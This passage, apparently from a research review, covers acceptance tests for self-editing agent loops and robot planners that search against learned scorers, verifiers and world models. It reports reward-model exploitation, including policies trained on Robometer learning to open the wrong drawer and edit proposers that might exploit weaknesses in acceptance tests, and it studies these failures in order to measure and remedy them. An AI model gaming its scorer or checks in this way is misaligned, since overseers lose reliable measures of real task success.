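One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting an edit. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and counts only tasks that one version solves and the other does not. Wealth grows by half when the edited version solves the task and shrinks by half when the incumbent does, and the loop accepts the edit if wealth reaches 20. If the edited version is no better than the incumbent, expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

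In experiments with a known improvement hidden among less useful edits, 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by the ordinary "keep if better" rule brought no real improvement. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Its guarantee applies to each edit separately, so a long run can still accumulate mistakes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by giving each successive edit a smaller share of a total error budget. The paper does not prove that the full method is safe when the system proposing the edits can learn to exploit remaining weaknesses in the test.

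Stricter tests also reject real improvements. The PACE rule requires at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with only 16 items. Hu and Tang derive a threshold that depends on how good proposals usually are. If $\mu$ is the average true effect of an edit and the errors are independent, the loop should accept the best edit only if its measured gain exceeds $-\mu e^2/s^2$. When the average edit lowers the score by seven points and $e=s$, the threshold is seven points. "Keep if better" uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average edit has no effect.

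For single decisions on 16 fresh items, a rule based on this idea beat "keep if better" by 0.77 points. In complete runs on reused items, it ended 2.1 points behind, but that difference could be due to chance. Choosing an edit on half the items and confirming it on the other half did not help either. This may be because part of the incumbent's score usually comes from luck on the same items. A new edit has to beat that inflated score, so "keep if better" may already be stricter than it looks. In one small experiment, drawing new items for every generation removed the incumbent's advantage. The loop then accepted twice as many changes and ended with a smaller true gain.

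Hu and Tang therefore recommend that studies report gains on items never used for selection, along with the uncertainty of the estimate, and they do not recommend any particular acceptance rule. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 such items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item loop uses for selection. In their runs, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many of the gains, and detecting an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

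## Robot planners that search against learned preferences

At every control step, a robot planner generates many short sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results, and executes only the first action of the highest-scoring one before planning again. Engineers traditionally write the scoring function by hand, but researchers can also learn it from people's comparisons of recorded robot movements, using the same Bradley–Terry model as reward models for chat assistants. Khattar and colleagues deliberately put errors into their robot verifier, but the errors in a learned scorer are unintended. Those errors can also build up, because each action determines the situation in which the planner chooses next.

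### Two ways to search for a plan

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) starts from a rough plan, such as the next 20 movements of an arm. At each control step, it then goes through five operations:

1. It adds random noise to the plan N times, which produces N different plans.
2. It simulates each plan from the robot's current state and adds up the scores along the way. The total for plan $i$ is $\hat J_i$.
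3. It gives each plan a weight that grows exponentially with its total score.
4. It averages the plans, action by action, using these weights.
5. It executes the first action of the averaged plan and starts again from the new state.

The weight of plan $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for costs, and adds that planners commonly shift the averaged plan forward by one step and use it to start the next search.

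Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ increases the selection pressure. Suppose three plans score 10, 9 and 5. At $\lambda=3$ their weights are 52%, 38% and 10%, and at $\lambda=1$ they are 73%, 27% and less than 1%. At $\lambda=0.1$ the top plan has practically all the weight, and MPPI becomes best-of-N over plans.

At higher temperatures, the robot executes an average that may not resemble any plan in the pool. If half of the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. This problem disappears as the weight concentrates on one plan.

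In the cross-entropy method, as *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes it, the planner draws action sequences from a normal distribution, simulates them, and refits the distribution to the best ones. It repeats this for several rounds, drawing each time from the refitted distribution. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) notes that the method is close to MPPI when only the mean of the distribution changes, but differs in giving all the top plans equal weight.

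Repeated refitting can make selection very strict. If each refitted distribution reproduced the surviving plans exactly, keeping the best tenth in each of five rounds would leave the top 0.001% of the original distribution. Faster search has a similar effect. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.7 to 22, so a planner with the same computing budget can search much more thoroughly.

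### Harder search with learned scorers

Bakshi and Bose tested how harder search affects true return, the total reward that the simulator assigns to an episode. In their main experiments, the generator produces 256 plans of 20 steps each by adding noise to the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The selector is MPPI with a small neural network that scores each step. The planner predicts outcomes with the real simulator, so errors in predicting movement do not affect the results. As a control, the researchers ran a perfect scorer, which uses the true reward.

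Two of the tasks use simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each robot's scorer learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other main tasks, a simulated arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For these, a program supplied up to 2,000 labels, with deliberate mistakes, that agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs.

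The researchers also labelled some of the arm clips themselves. They watched two clips side by side in random order and could answer "can't tell". On the pairs they decided, they agreed with the true ranking about 97% of the time.

The table shows average true returns. Gentle search means $\lambda=3$ and hard search means $\lambda=0.01$. "Equal weights" averages all the noisy plans without using scores.

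| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

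The human labels led to the largest loss. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search, but in 0 of 20 under hard search. The cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10 without any search. Combining both researchers' labels, 500 in total, did not help. With the perfect scorer, hard search did better than the cloned policy, so the pools contained good plans and the failures came from the learned scores.

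Human labels sometimes gave better results than synthetic ones. On the plate task, hard search reached a return of 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. More labels did not reliably help. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319.

The results for the running robots are less clear. HalfCheetah's return fell substantially between gentle and hard search, but the cloned policy's average of 412 has a standard error of 114, so it is uncertain whether hard search did worse than no search. On Hopper, even the perfect scorer ended 106 points below the cloned policy under hard search, compared with 146 for the learned scorer, so most of the learned scorer's loss did not come from scoring errors. Under harder search, the robot usually fell over before the episode ended, and a 20-step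 plan is too short to reveal the danger of falling.

On the window task, search raised the return at every number of labels, from 295 with equal weights to between 375 and 392 with hard search. Adding random noise to the cloned policy's plan usually makes it worse, so selection has to make up for that loss before it can improve on the original. On the window task, noise lowered a plan's true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, noise lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection recovered only part of the loss.

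Bakshi and Bose also tested a version of the cross-entropy method that favours plans on which five scorers disagree. It was the strongest planner with the perfect scorer, but with learned scorers it did worst on the arm tasks. On the plate task, it scored 68 and never succeeded. The failure persisted without the preference for disagreement and with the same number of simulated plans as MPPI, so a stronger optimizer was better at finding the scorer's errors.

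### Why accurate scorers gave no warning

Developers usually check a scorer on held-out comparisons, which are labelled pairs not used for training. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but on the planner's own proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If scores and returns are jointly normal, a scorer with correlation $\rho$ orders a share $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs correctly. For 0.07, that is 52%, barely better than chance.

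The two tests contain very different pairs. The labelled clips came from separate episodes with varying amounts of noise, so many pairs differed obviously in quality. The planner compares 256 variations of one plan, all starting from the same state. A scorer can recognise a badly failed attempt without being able to tell which of two similar reaches will catch the handle.

A poor result on the labelled data can be misleading too. The Hopper scorer's per-step correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on that data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. The correlation on proposals predicted the initial effect of gentle selection to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings, while the usual held-out checks were unrelated to that effect.

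The human drawer labels show why close comparisons matter. Of the 300 pairs, the labeller judged 55 too close to call, and training treated these as ties, which pushes the two clips towards equal scores. Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on several versions of the same data:

| Training pairs, ordered by true return | Drawer opened under hard search |
|---|---|
| All 300 pairs | 6 of 10 runs |
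| 245 pairs, after removing 55 at random | 6 of 10 runs |
| Only the 245 pairs that the labeller had decided | 0 of 10 runs |

Removing random pairs did no harm, but removing close pairs eliminated all the successes. The labeller's mistakes on decided pairs cannot explain this, because the researchers had corrected them. Leaving out ties also makes the labels look better, since the 97.6% agreement covers only pairs that were easy enough to decide. Even the complete true ordering of 300 pairs was not enough to match the cloned policy.

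### Two patterns of exploitation

The scorer's estimate of the executed episode sometimes rose as the true return fell. This happened on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the arm moved into a corner the labelled data didn't cover and stayed there because the scorer rated it highly. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as extremal Goodhart.

The scorer's estimate fell along with the true return both with human labels and on the plate task. In one recorded drawer episode, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The researchers interpret this pattern as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, with the planner picking a plan whose score is too high by luck, executing one action, and then abandoning the plan for another that looks better. As a result, the robot may never complete any of these plans.

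A developer who compared the scorer's estimates under gentle and hard search would notice the second kind of failure, but the first would look like progress. The explanations remain tentative because the experiments did not isolate the mechanisms.

Whether search helps in unfamiliar states depends on whether the scorer ranks the available plans correctly there. On the window task, the robot spent most of its time in states outside the labelled data even without search, and search still helped, so unfamiliar states alone do not explain the failures. In most of the settings where search did harm, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in the states that hard search reached than in those that the cloned policy visited.

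### How hard a planner can safely search

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how much a scorer's errors can reduce the benefit of search. For a single state with N proposed plans, the error of plan $i$ is $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$, its score minus its true return, with both measured on the same scale. An error shared by all plans does not change which plan is chosen, so only the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, $\sigma_e$, matters.

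The limit also depends on how far the planner's weights $p_i$ are from equal weights. This distance is

$$s(p)=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (Np_i-1)^2},$$

which is the square root of the chi-squared distance, without the factor of one half in Huang and colleagues' version. It is zero for equal weights and $\sqrt{N-1}$ when one plan has all the weight. Let $\hat\Delta(p)$ be the average score under the planner's weights minus the average under equal weights, and let $\Delta(p)$ be the same difference in true return. The change-of-measure lemma states that

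$$|\Delta(p)-\hat\Delta(p)|\le \sigma_e\,s(p).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted gain can be wrong by at most the spread of the errors times the distance from equal weights. No smaller bound is possible, because an error that overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight reaches it.

If the error spread is at most $\sigma$, the planner can therefore guarantee a true gain of $\hat\Delta(p)-\sigma s(p)$. The optimal-temperature theorem finds the weights that make this guarantee as large as possible. If $\sigma$ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weights can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all the plans equally. Otherwise, the best weights are

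$$p_i=\frac1N\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat J_i-c}{\lambda}\right),\qquad\text{with}\quad \lambda\,s(p)=\sigma.$$

The constant $c$ makes the weights add up to one and also acts as a cut-off, like the one in Huang and colleagues' pessimism algorithm. The condition on the right sets the temperature. The planner can check this condition from its own weights once it has an estimate of $\sigma$.

Suppose four plans score 6, 4, 2 and 0, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Choosing only the top plan gives a predicted gain of 3 and a distance of $\sqrt3$, so the guaranteed gain is $3-1.73\sigma$.

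| Error spread σ | Guarantee for the top plan alone | Best weights | Guarantee for the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% | 1.29 |
| 2 | −0.46 | 54%, 33%, 13%, 0% | 0.18 |
| 2.24 | −0.87 | 25% each | 0 |

For $\sigma=2$, the four plans are really worth 2.54, 5.15, 3.15 and 1.15 in the worst case, so the top-scoring plan is 0.46 below the average of 3. Spreading the weight protects the planner because no error of the same size can affect all the favoured plans as badly.

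The guarantee requires a much better scorer when choosing one plan out of 256. The distance is about 16, while the highest of 256 normally distributed scores is typically only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The guarantee is therefore positive only if the error spread is below about 18% of the score spread, or a correlation of about 0.98 with true return. With the drawer scorer's correlation of 0.07, the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread, so the theorem allows almost no search. A scorer with a lower correlation can still do well in practice, since real errors are rarely arranged in the worst possible way.

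Bakshi and Bose checked the theorem at 2,042 states, using the true error spread. The recommended weights never gave a lower true return than equal weights. Hard MPPI search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. An arm episode has 150 steps, so the planner has many chances to reach such a state.

A guarantee at each state does not cover the whole episode. On the plate task, selection gains summed over the episode stayed positive, but the robot still did badly because the value of a 20-step plan poorly predicted what happened afterwards. Noise in the proposals also still hurts performance, despite the theorem.

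### Calibration, ensembles and new labels

In practice, the planner must estimate the error spread $\sigma$. The proposed calibration has a person rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and $c$ now denotes the share of pairs on which the scorer agrees. The estimated correlation is $\hat\rho=\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$, and the planner sets $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the current scores. At 75% agreement, $\hat\rho$ and $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ are both 0.71. At 50% agreement or less, the planner stops searching and weights all plans equally.

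An ensemble needs no new labels. The cautious version averages five networks' scores for each plan and subtracts one standard deviation. A third remedy is to label episodes that the planner produces. For the drawer, the researchers trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, ran the planner with it, and labelled 250 pairs from the resulting episodes, which kept the total at 500 labels.

The table gives the average true return and, in brackets, the number of successful runs. Every row uses hard search except the first and the calibrated planner's.

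| Planner | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| No safeguard | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Calibrated on 100 pairs | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Half the labels from the planner's episodes | 834 (8/10) | not tested | not tested |
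| Same labels, with cautious ensemble | 975 (10/10) | not tested | not tested |

Calibration was the safest remedy, but it never beat the cloned policy on these tasks. With human labels, it consistently turned the search off, and the remaining difference between 852 and 898 comes from averaging noisy plans. A controller could avoid that loss by executing the cloned policy's action whenever calibration ruled out search. Calibration did improve on the cloned policy on Hopper, but on the window task it was conservative enough to lose some of the benefit of search.

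In these tests, an oracle ranked the 100 pairs by true return. Results varied when two researchers judged the pairs instead. Calibrated with one researcher's judgements, the planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other's, it barely searched and opened the drawer in all 10. Both researchers had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining pairs were easier, which made the scorer look more reliable than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10. That researcher had also labelled the scorer's training data, so calibration with the same person's judgements couldn't detect mistakes the scorer had learned from them.

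The ensemble worked when the planner exploited unfamiliar states, because the five networks tended to disagree there. Elsewhere, shared errors limited its benefit, and the networks' disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

Labelling the planner's own episodes addressed the cause more directly and raised the drawer return from 504 to 834. Combining this with the cautious ensemble was the only remedy in the table that beat the cloned policy. But the test covered only one task and used synthetic labels, and people might find many of the new pairs too similar to judge.

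### Larger verifiers and physical robots

These planning experiments used simulated robots and small scorers, with only 10 runs in most settings. The human labels came from two people on two tasks. One check suggests that the problem is not specific to scorers that receive exact positions. A scorer that used camera images had a held-out accuracy of 0.87, yet hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. The decline also persisted when the planner used a learned dynamics model to predict movements.

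Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N selection of single actions, which is common with robot foundation models. The candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With a verifier trained on 500 synthetic pairs, the drawer return fell from 755 for one noisy action to 530 at N=16, and the plate return fell from 878 to 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat one noisy action at every N. Even a perfect verifier only matched the return of the original noise-free action, so selection could add little in this test.

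Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) had more room for improvement in *RoboMonkey*. Their generator was OpenVLA, which turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. The system draws five actions from OpenVLA, fits a normal distribution to the movements and decides by majority vote whether to open or close the gripper. It then draws 16 candidates from this distribution, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier picks one. The verifier learned from 20 million synthetic comparisons, in which the action closer to a human demonstrator's counted as better.

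On a physical robot, with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. In simulation, it raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 6.7 points on another, for which the researchers retrained the verifier. The results on the first set are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several pool sizes and reported the best result for each task. The physical trials used a fixed pool size.

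Kwok and colleagues also compared verifiers on recorded situations, measuring how far the chosen action was from the demonstrator's. With V-GPS, an earlier learned value function, this error rose beyond eight samples. With RoboMonkey's verifier, it kept falling up to 64 samples and ended 21% below the error of OpenVLA's default action. RoboMonkey's verifier therefore resisted overoptimization on the quantity it had learned to predict. The test is weaker evidence about task success when choosing among more samples, because an action can be close to the demonstrator's and still miss the handle.

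Verifiers still fail outside their training data. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, found that RoboMonkey often failed to pick the best action when they deliberately phrased instructions in difficult ways. Their system rewords each instruction eight times and draws five actions for each version, which also broadens the pool of candidate actions. A new verifier then chooses the wording and the action. The success rate rose by 16 percentage points on familiar simulated tasks and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Using one random rewording without the verifier changed the results by about one point, so rewording alone did not explain the gain.

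Training on the policy's own attempts also worked well. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on successful and failed episodes from the policy whose actions it will rank. It puts more weight on moments when the policy's candidates differ, such as just before a grasp, because the choice matters little during routine movement. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a pool of 16 candidates led to both successes and failures at only 6 of 48 recorded decision points, which provides some support for the idea that the choice matters only at certain moments.

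Park and colleagues tested several policies, one of which succeeded 83.5% of the time on a set of long simulated tasks with a single sample. Their verifier raised success to 84.0% with four candidates and 89.3% with 32. A rule that picked the most typical candidate reached 84.5% with eight candidates but only 82.3% with 32. On a physical robot, the verifier raised success from 58.3% to 71.9% over 96 episodes per method. In a separate simulation test, choosing a random candidate was only about one point better than taking a single sample, so nearly all of the gain there came from the verifier's scores.

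These gains are compatible with the losses that Bakshi and Bose measured. The successful verifiers learned from far more comparisons, or from the policy's own successes and failures, and the experiments stopped at moderate pool sizes. Optimization can be much stronger when developers train a policy to maximise a reward model's score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Robometer, a large reward model that scores videos of robot behaviour. The robot had to open the middle drawer.

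Training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Rewarding actual task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

Robometer had looked reliable beforehand, scoring the success higher in 85% of random pairs of one success and one failure. But this dropped to 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, which kept the overall figure high. Wrong-drawer attempts scored well above the robot's average attempt, so training made them more common, as the covariance identity predicts for faults that correlate with high scores.

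To repair the problem, Luo and colleagues redrew the videos that Robometer received, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The problem was predictable before training, because it showed up in the scores of the original policy's attempts.

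Such tests are still rare in robotics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 robot verifiers up to July 2026 and found that researchers had mostly measured agreement on fixed recordings, not what happens when a policy optimizes against the verifier. It proposes using both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training to score a policy before and after training. If the policy's score rises by 20 points on the training verifier and 5 on the panel, only a quarter of the apparent gain shows up in the panel's scores. Even that quarter is uncertain if the panel shares the training verifier's errors, so some attempts still need an independent check of whether the robot completed the task.

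## Planners that score futures predicted by a world model

Bakshi and Bose's planner mostly used the real simulator to predict movements, but a robot that relies on a camera usually has no simulator of its surroundings. It can instead plan with a visual world model, a network trained on recordings to predict how a scene changes when the robot acts.

In these planners, an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and a predictor computes the latent that a sequence of actions would lead to. The user sets the task with an image of the desired result. The planner generates many action sequences, usually with the cross-entropy method, and picks the one whose predicted final latent is closest to the latent of the goal image. It typically executes only the first few actions before planning again from a new image.

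The distance between latents serves as a cost, so lower is better:

$$c(a) = \lVert \hat z(a) - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\hat z(a)$ is the predicted latent at the end of sequence $a$, and $z_g$ is the latent of the goal picture. The real-outcome cost $c_{\text{real}}(a)$ is computed from the image the robot would reach if it executed the sequence. The planner's cost is $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$, where $\epsilon(a)$ is the error introduced by the prediction.

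The selector's scoring error now has two sources. The predictor may be wrong about the outcome, and the latent distance may be a poor measure of progress even when the prediction is right. In simulation, researchers can separate the two by executing every candidate from the same starting state and computing the latent distance with the actual resulting image in place of the predicted one.

### From 72 to 288 proposals

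In *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how pool size affects the choice. Their simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a target position and, in some cases, a target rotation. They executed every candidate sequence in 32 pools of each size and called a sequence feasible if it brought the cube close enough to the target.

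| Target | Pool size | Pools with a feasible sequence | Lowest-cost sequence feasible | Infeasible sequences ahead of the best feasible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 24 | 0.906 | 0.469 | 2.0 |
| Position | 72 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 4.3 |
| Position | 288 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 16.9 |
| Position and rotation | 24 | 0.906 | 0.500 | 1.5 |
| Position and rotation | 72 | 1.000 | 0.344 | 4.3 |
| Position and rotation | 288 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 18.3 |

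For position targets, the planner picked a feasible sequence in 12 of 32 pools when the pools had 72 proposals each, but in only 2 of 32 when they had 288. Every pool contained at least one feasible sequence, so the drop cannot be due to a lack of feasible candidates.

Li and colleagues explain it with an identity of the same form as the one for faulty picks in the 1% example. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that an infeasible sequence has a predicted cost of at most $t$. If a pool contains $n$ infeasible sequences with independent costs, then

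$$P(\text{at least one costs } t \text{ or less}) = 1-(1-F(t))^n .$$

If $F(t)$ is 1%, this probability is 52% for 72 infeasible sequences and 94% for 288, although no individual prediction has become worse.

A larger pool also contains more feasible sequences, and the best of those should have a lower cost too, so the identity alone does not imply worse choices. If feasible and infeasible sequences had the same distribution of costs, the number of infeasible sequences ranked ahead of the best feasible one would stay roughly constant as the pool grew. Instead, it grew about fourfold with the pool, staying at about 6% of all candidates. The extra feasible sequences therefore did little to lower the best feasible cost, while more infeasible ones had costs below it. The cross-entropy method may add to the problem, because it steers later proposals towards low predicted costs whether or not the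 predictions are right.

Replacing the latent distance with a reachability cost function reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. A network had learned this function from how far apart in time two states were in recorded episodes. With it, the share of feasible picks for position targets still fell from 0.281 to 0.188.

The decline also did not appear in every test. For a third type of target, the share was low throughout, at 0.062 for the two smaller pools and 0.094 for the largest. In complete episodes where the robot had to lower and release a cube it was already holding, picking the lowest-cost sequence succeeded in 6.7% of 75 tasks with 72 proposals and 13.3% with 288. With a separately trained world model, success rates on 512 tasks were nearly the same, at 70.3% and 70.1%.

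### Predictor or distance?

In another 48 pools, Li and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the information used to rank them. The top-ranked sequence was feasible in 0.292 of the pools when ranked by predicted outcomes, 0.500 when ranked by latents encoded after execution, and 0.542 when ranked by true physical error, which is the oracle choice. Wrong predictions thus accounted for 10 of the 12 pools in which better selection would have helped, and the latent distance for the other two. The test used a single set of pools, so it does not show how the split between these two causes changes with pool size.

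Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found a different result on cube tasks with the same type of world model. They compared how well the cost ranked 300 candidates using predicted outcomes and then real ones. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target pose, the cost's rank correlation with physical error rose from 0.464 to 0.975. On PushT, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, it rose from 0.193 to 0.631. On the cube task it was near zero in both cases, so better predictions would not have fixed the ranking. The two studies may disagree because they used different candidates, and because this one measured the ranking of the whole pool while the other measured only the top pick.

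A small average prediction error is also weak evidence of good choices. An error that shifts all the predicted outcomes in the same direction can be large but have little effect on their order. Min and colleagues split the error into this shared part and the part that differs between actions. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the part that differs improved the ranking and the quality of the top candidates more than correcting the shared part did, even though this left more total error. In a separate test of another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

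### Averaging similar sequences

Li and colleagues propose a selection rule that relies less on the single lowest cost. If feasible sequences lie in a region where small changes do little harm, a good sequence should have similar neighbours that also score well. A sequence that owes its low cost to a prediction error may be more isolated. Their method, Adjacent Set Action Reconstruction (ASAR), works as follows:

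1. It keeps the 80 sequences with the lowest costs.
2. It compares their opening actions and measures how far each sequence is from its three nearest neighbours.
3. It takes the least isolated sequence as a centre and gathers 12 sequences with similar openings.
4. It averages these 12, giving more weight to those with low costs and those close to the centre.
5. It mixes this average with the lowest-cost sequence in a ratio of nine to one.

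On the 75 lowering tasks, this raised success from 6.7% to 34.7% with 72 proposals and from 13.3% to 32.0% with 288. Part of the gain comes from averaging itself, since a plain average of the lowest-cost sequences succeeded in 21.3% of the tasks in a separate run with 288 proposals.

The evidence for the isolation argument is mixed. In 31 pools where the lowest-cost sequence failed, it was more isolated than the lowest-cost successful sequence in only 55% of them, which is consistent with chance. Successful sequences with close neighbours were common, but they did not necessarily rank highly by cost.

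Averaging also cannot supply a behaviour that is missing from the candidates. Of 42 tasks that required grasping, lifting, moving and releasing the cube, ASAR completed two and the lowest-cost rule completed five. A variant of the method did not clearly improve results on Reacher or PushT.

### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can fail because it never tried a good action sequence or because it ranked a bad one above a good one. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these cases using tasks with a known solution. They took 64 short stretches of expert demonstrations on PushT and used the final image of each as the goal, so the expert's own actions solve the task.

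For every task, the cross-entropy method evaluated 9,000 action sequences over 30 rounds. The researchers recorded the 900 from the first, middle and last rounds and executed them all. They also used the planner's cost function to score the expert's actions, which the planner had not been given. A failed task is a search failure if the expert's actions have a lower cost than every recorded candidate, because the planner would have selected them if its search had generated them. Otherwise it is a scoring failure.

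The planner failed on 20 of the 64 tasks, with 17 search failures and three scoring failures. An oracle choosing among the 900 executed candidates would have fixed only the three scoring failures, so better selection from those candidates could have raised the number of solved tasks from 44 to at most 47.

Full success on PushT requires both the block and the pusher to end in the right place. In a second version, the researchers used the pusher's known dynamics to restrict the search to plans that end with the pusher at its goal. This cut the failures from 20 to eight. All eight remaining failures were search failures, and none of the candidates recorded for them succeeded.

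Jia and colleagues warn that neither label necessarily identifies the only cause of a failure. After a search failure, the cost may still misrank other candidates, and after a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other solutions. The two stages also influence each other, because the cost determines where the cross-entropy method samples next, so a misleading cost in an early round can create what later looks like a coverage gap.

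One of the 8,100 unrecorded candidates might also have scored better than the expert's solution, in which case a failure labeled as a search failure should have been labeled a scoring failure. The researchers compared the expert's solution with every candidate on 96 further PushT tasks. Search failures still made up 29 of 34 failures with the world model DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with another world model, JEPA-WM.

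The balance was reversed on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons. None of the 67 failures with DINO-WM or the 85 with JEPA-WM was a search failure. The 25 failures in a simulated kitchen, where most tasks required little more than reaching, were not search failures either.

A scoring label puts a minimum on the prediction error. Suppose the known solution $\bar a$ has a real-outcome cost of zero and every candidate has one of at least $\Delta$. If some candidate $a$ nevertheless has a predicted cost no higher than the solution's, then

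$$\epsilon(\bar a) - \epsilon(a) \ge c_{\text{real}}(a) \ge \Delta .$$

On Metaworld with DINO-WM, the median predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solution and 0.32 for the planner's lowest-cost candidate, but their real-outcome costs were 0 and 0.63, respectively. The latent distance itself worked well on these tasks. A randomly chosen successful plan had a lower real-outcome cost than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time, but a lower predicted cost only 54% of the time.

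### When more search helps

If most failures are search failures, a larger search should help. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that it helped a lot on PushT with the same two types of world model. The table gives their results for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes in which the robot planned once without correcting its course. The planner executed an average of the best action sequences from the last round, and Zhang and Li also executed each candidate from that round separately.

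| Search | Executed plan succeeds | Some final candidate succeeds | Lowest-cost candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds of 64 | 12.5% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| 30 rounds of 300 | 67.4% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

After the large search, the cost function ranked the final candidates no better than chance. The choice among them hardly mattered, because the cost function had already steered the proposals towards good sequences in earlier rounds. Testing only the last round would make the cost function look useless, and the success rate alone would hide how poorly it ranked the final candidates.

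Replanning can also hide selection errors. In PointMaze, a ball has to reach a marked place in a maze. The small search left a successful candidate in the final pool in 90.3% of episodes, but the lowest-cost candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. The planner still reached the goal in 89.6% of episodes when it could replan after each step.

A planner still needs search even when its predictions are perfect. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's predictor with exact dynamics and kept the same cost function and search budget. The planner barely improved, and its remaining failures were search failures. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports that the necessary search budget varies considerably between models and tasks, and that a smaller search can sometimes match the full one.

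Jia and colleagues tested a search with four times as many candidates on PushT and Metaworld tasks. On PushT, the larger search raised the number of solved tasks from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the number fell from 45 to 43 of 112 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a gain that could be due to chance. The larger search found a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks with each model, but the real-outcome cost did not fall with it. With DINO-WM, the median real-outcome cost rose from 0.63 to 0.67.

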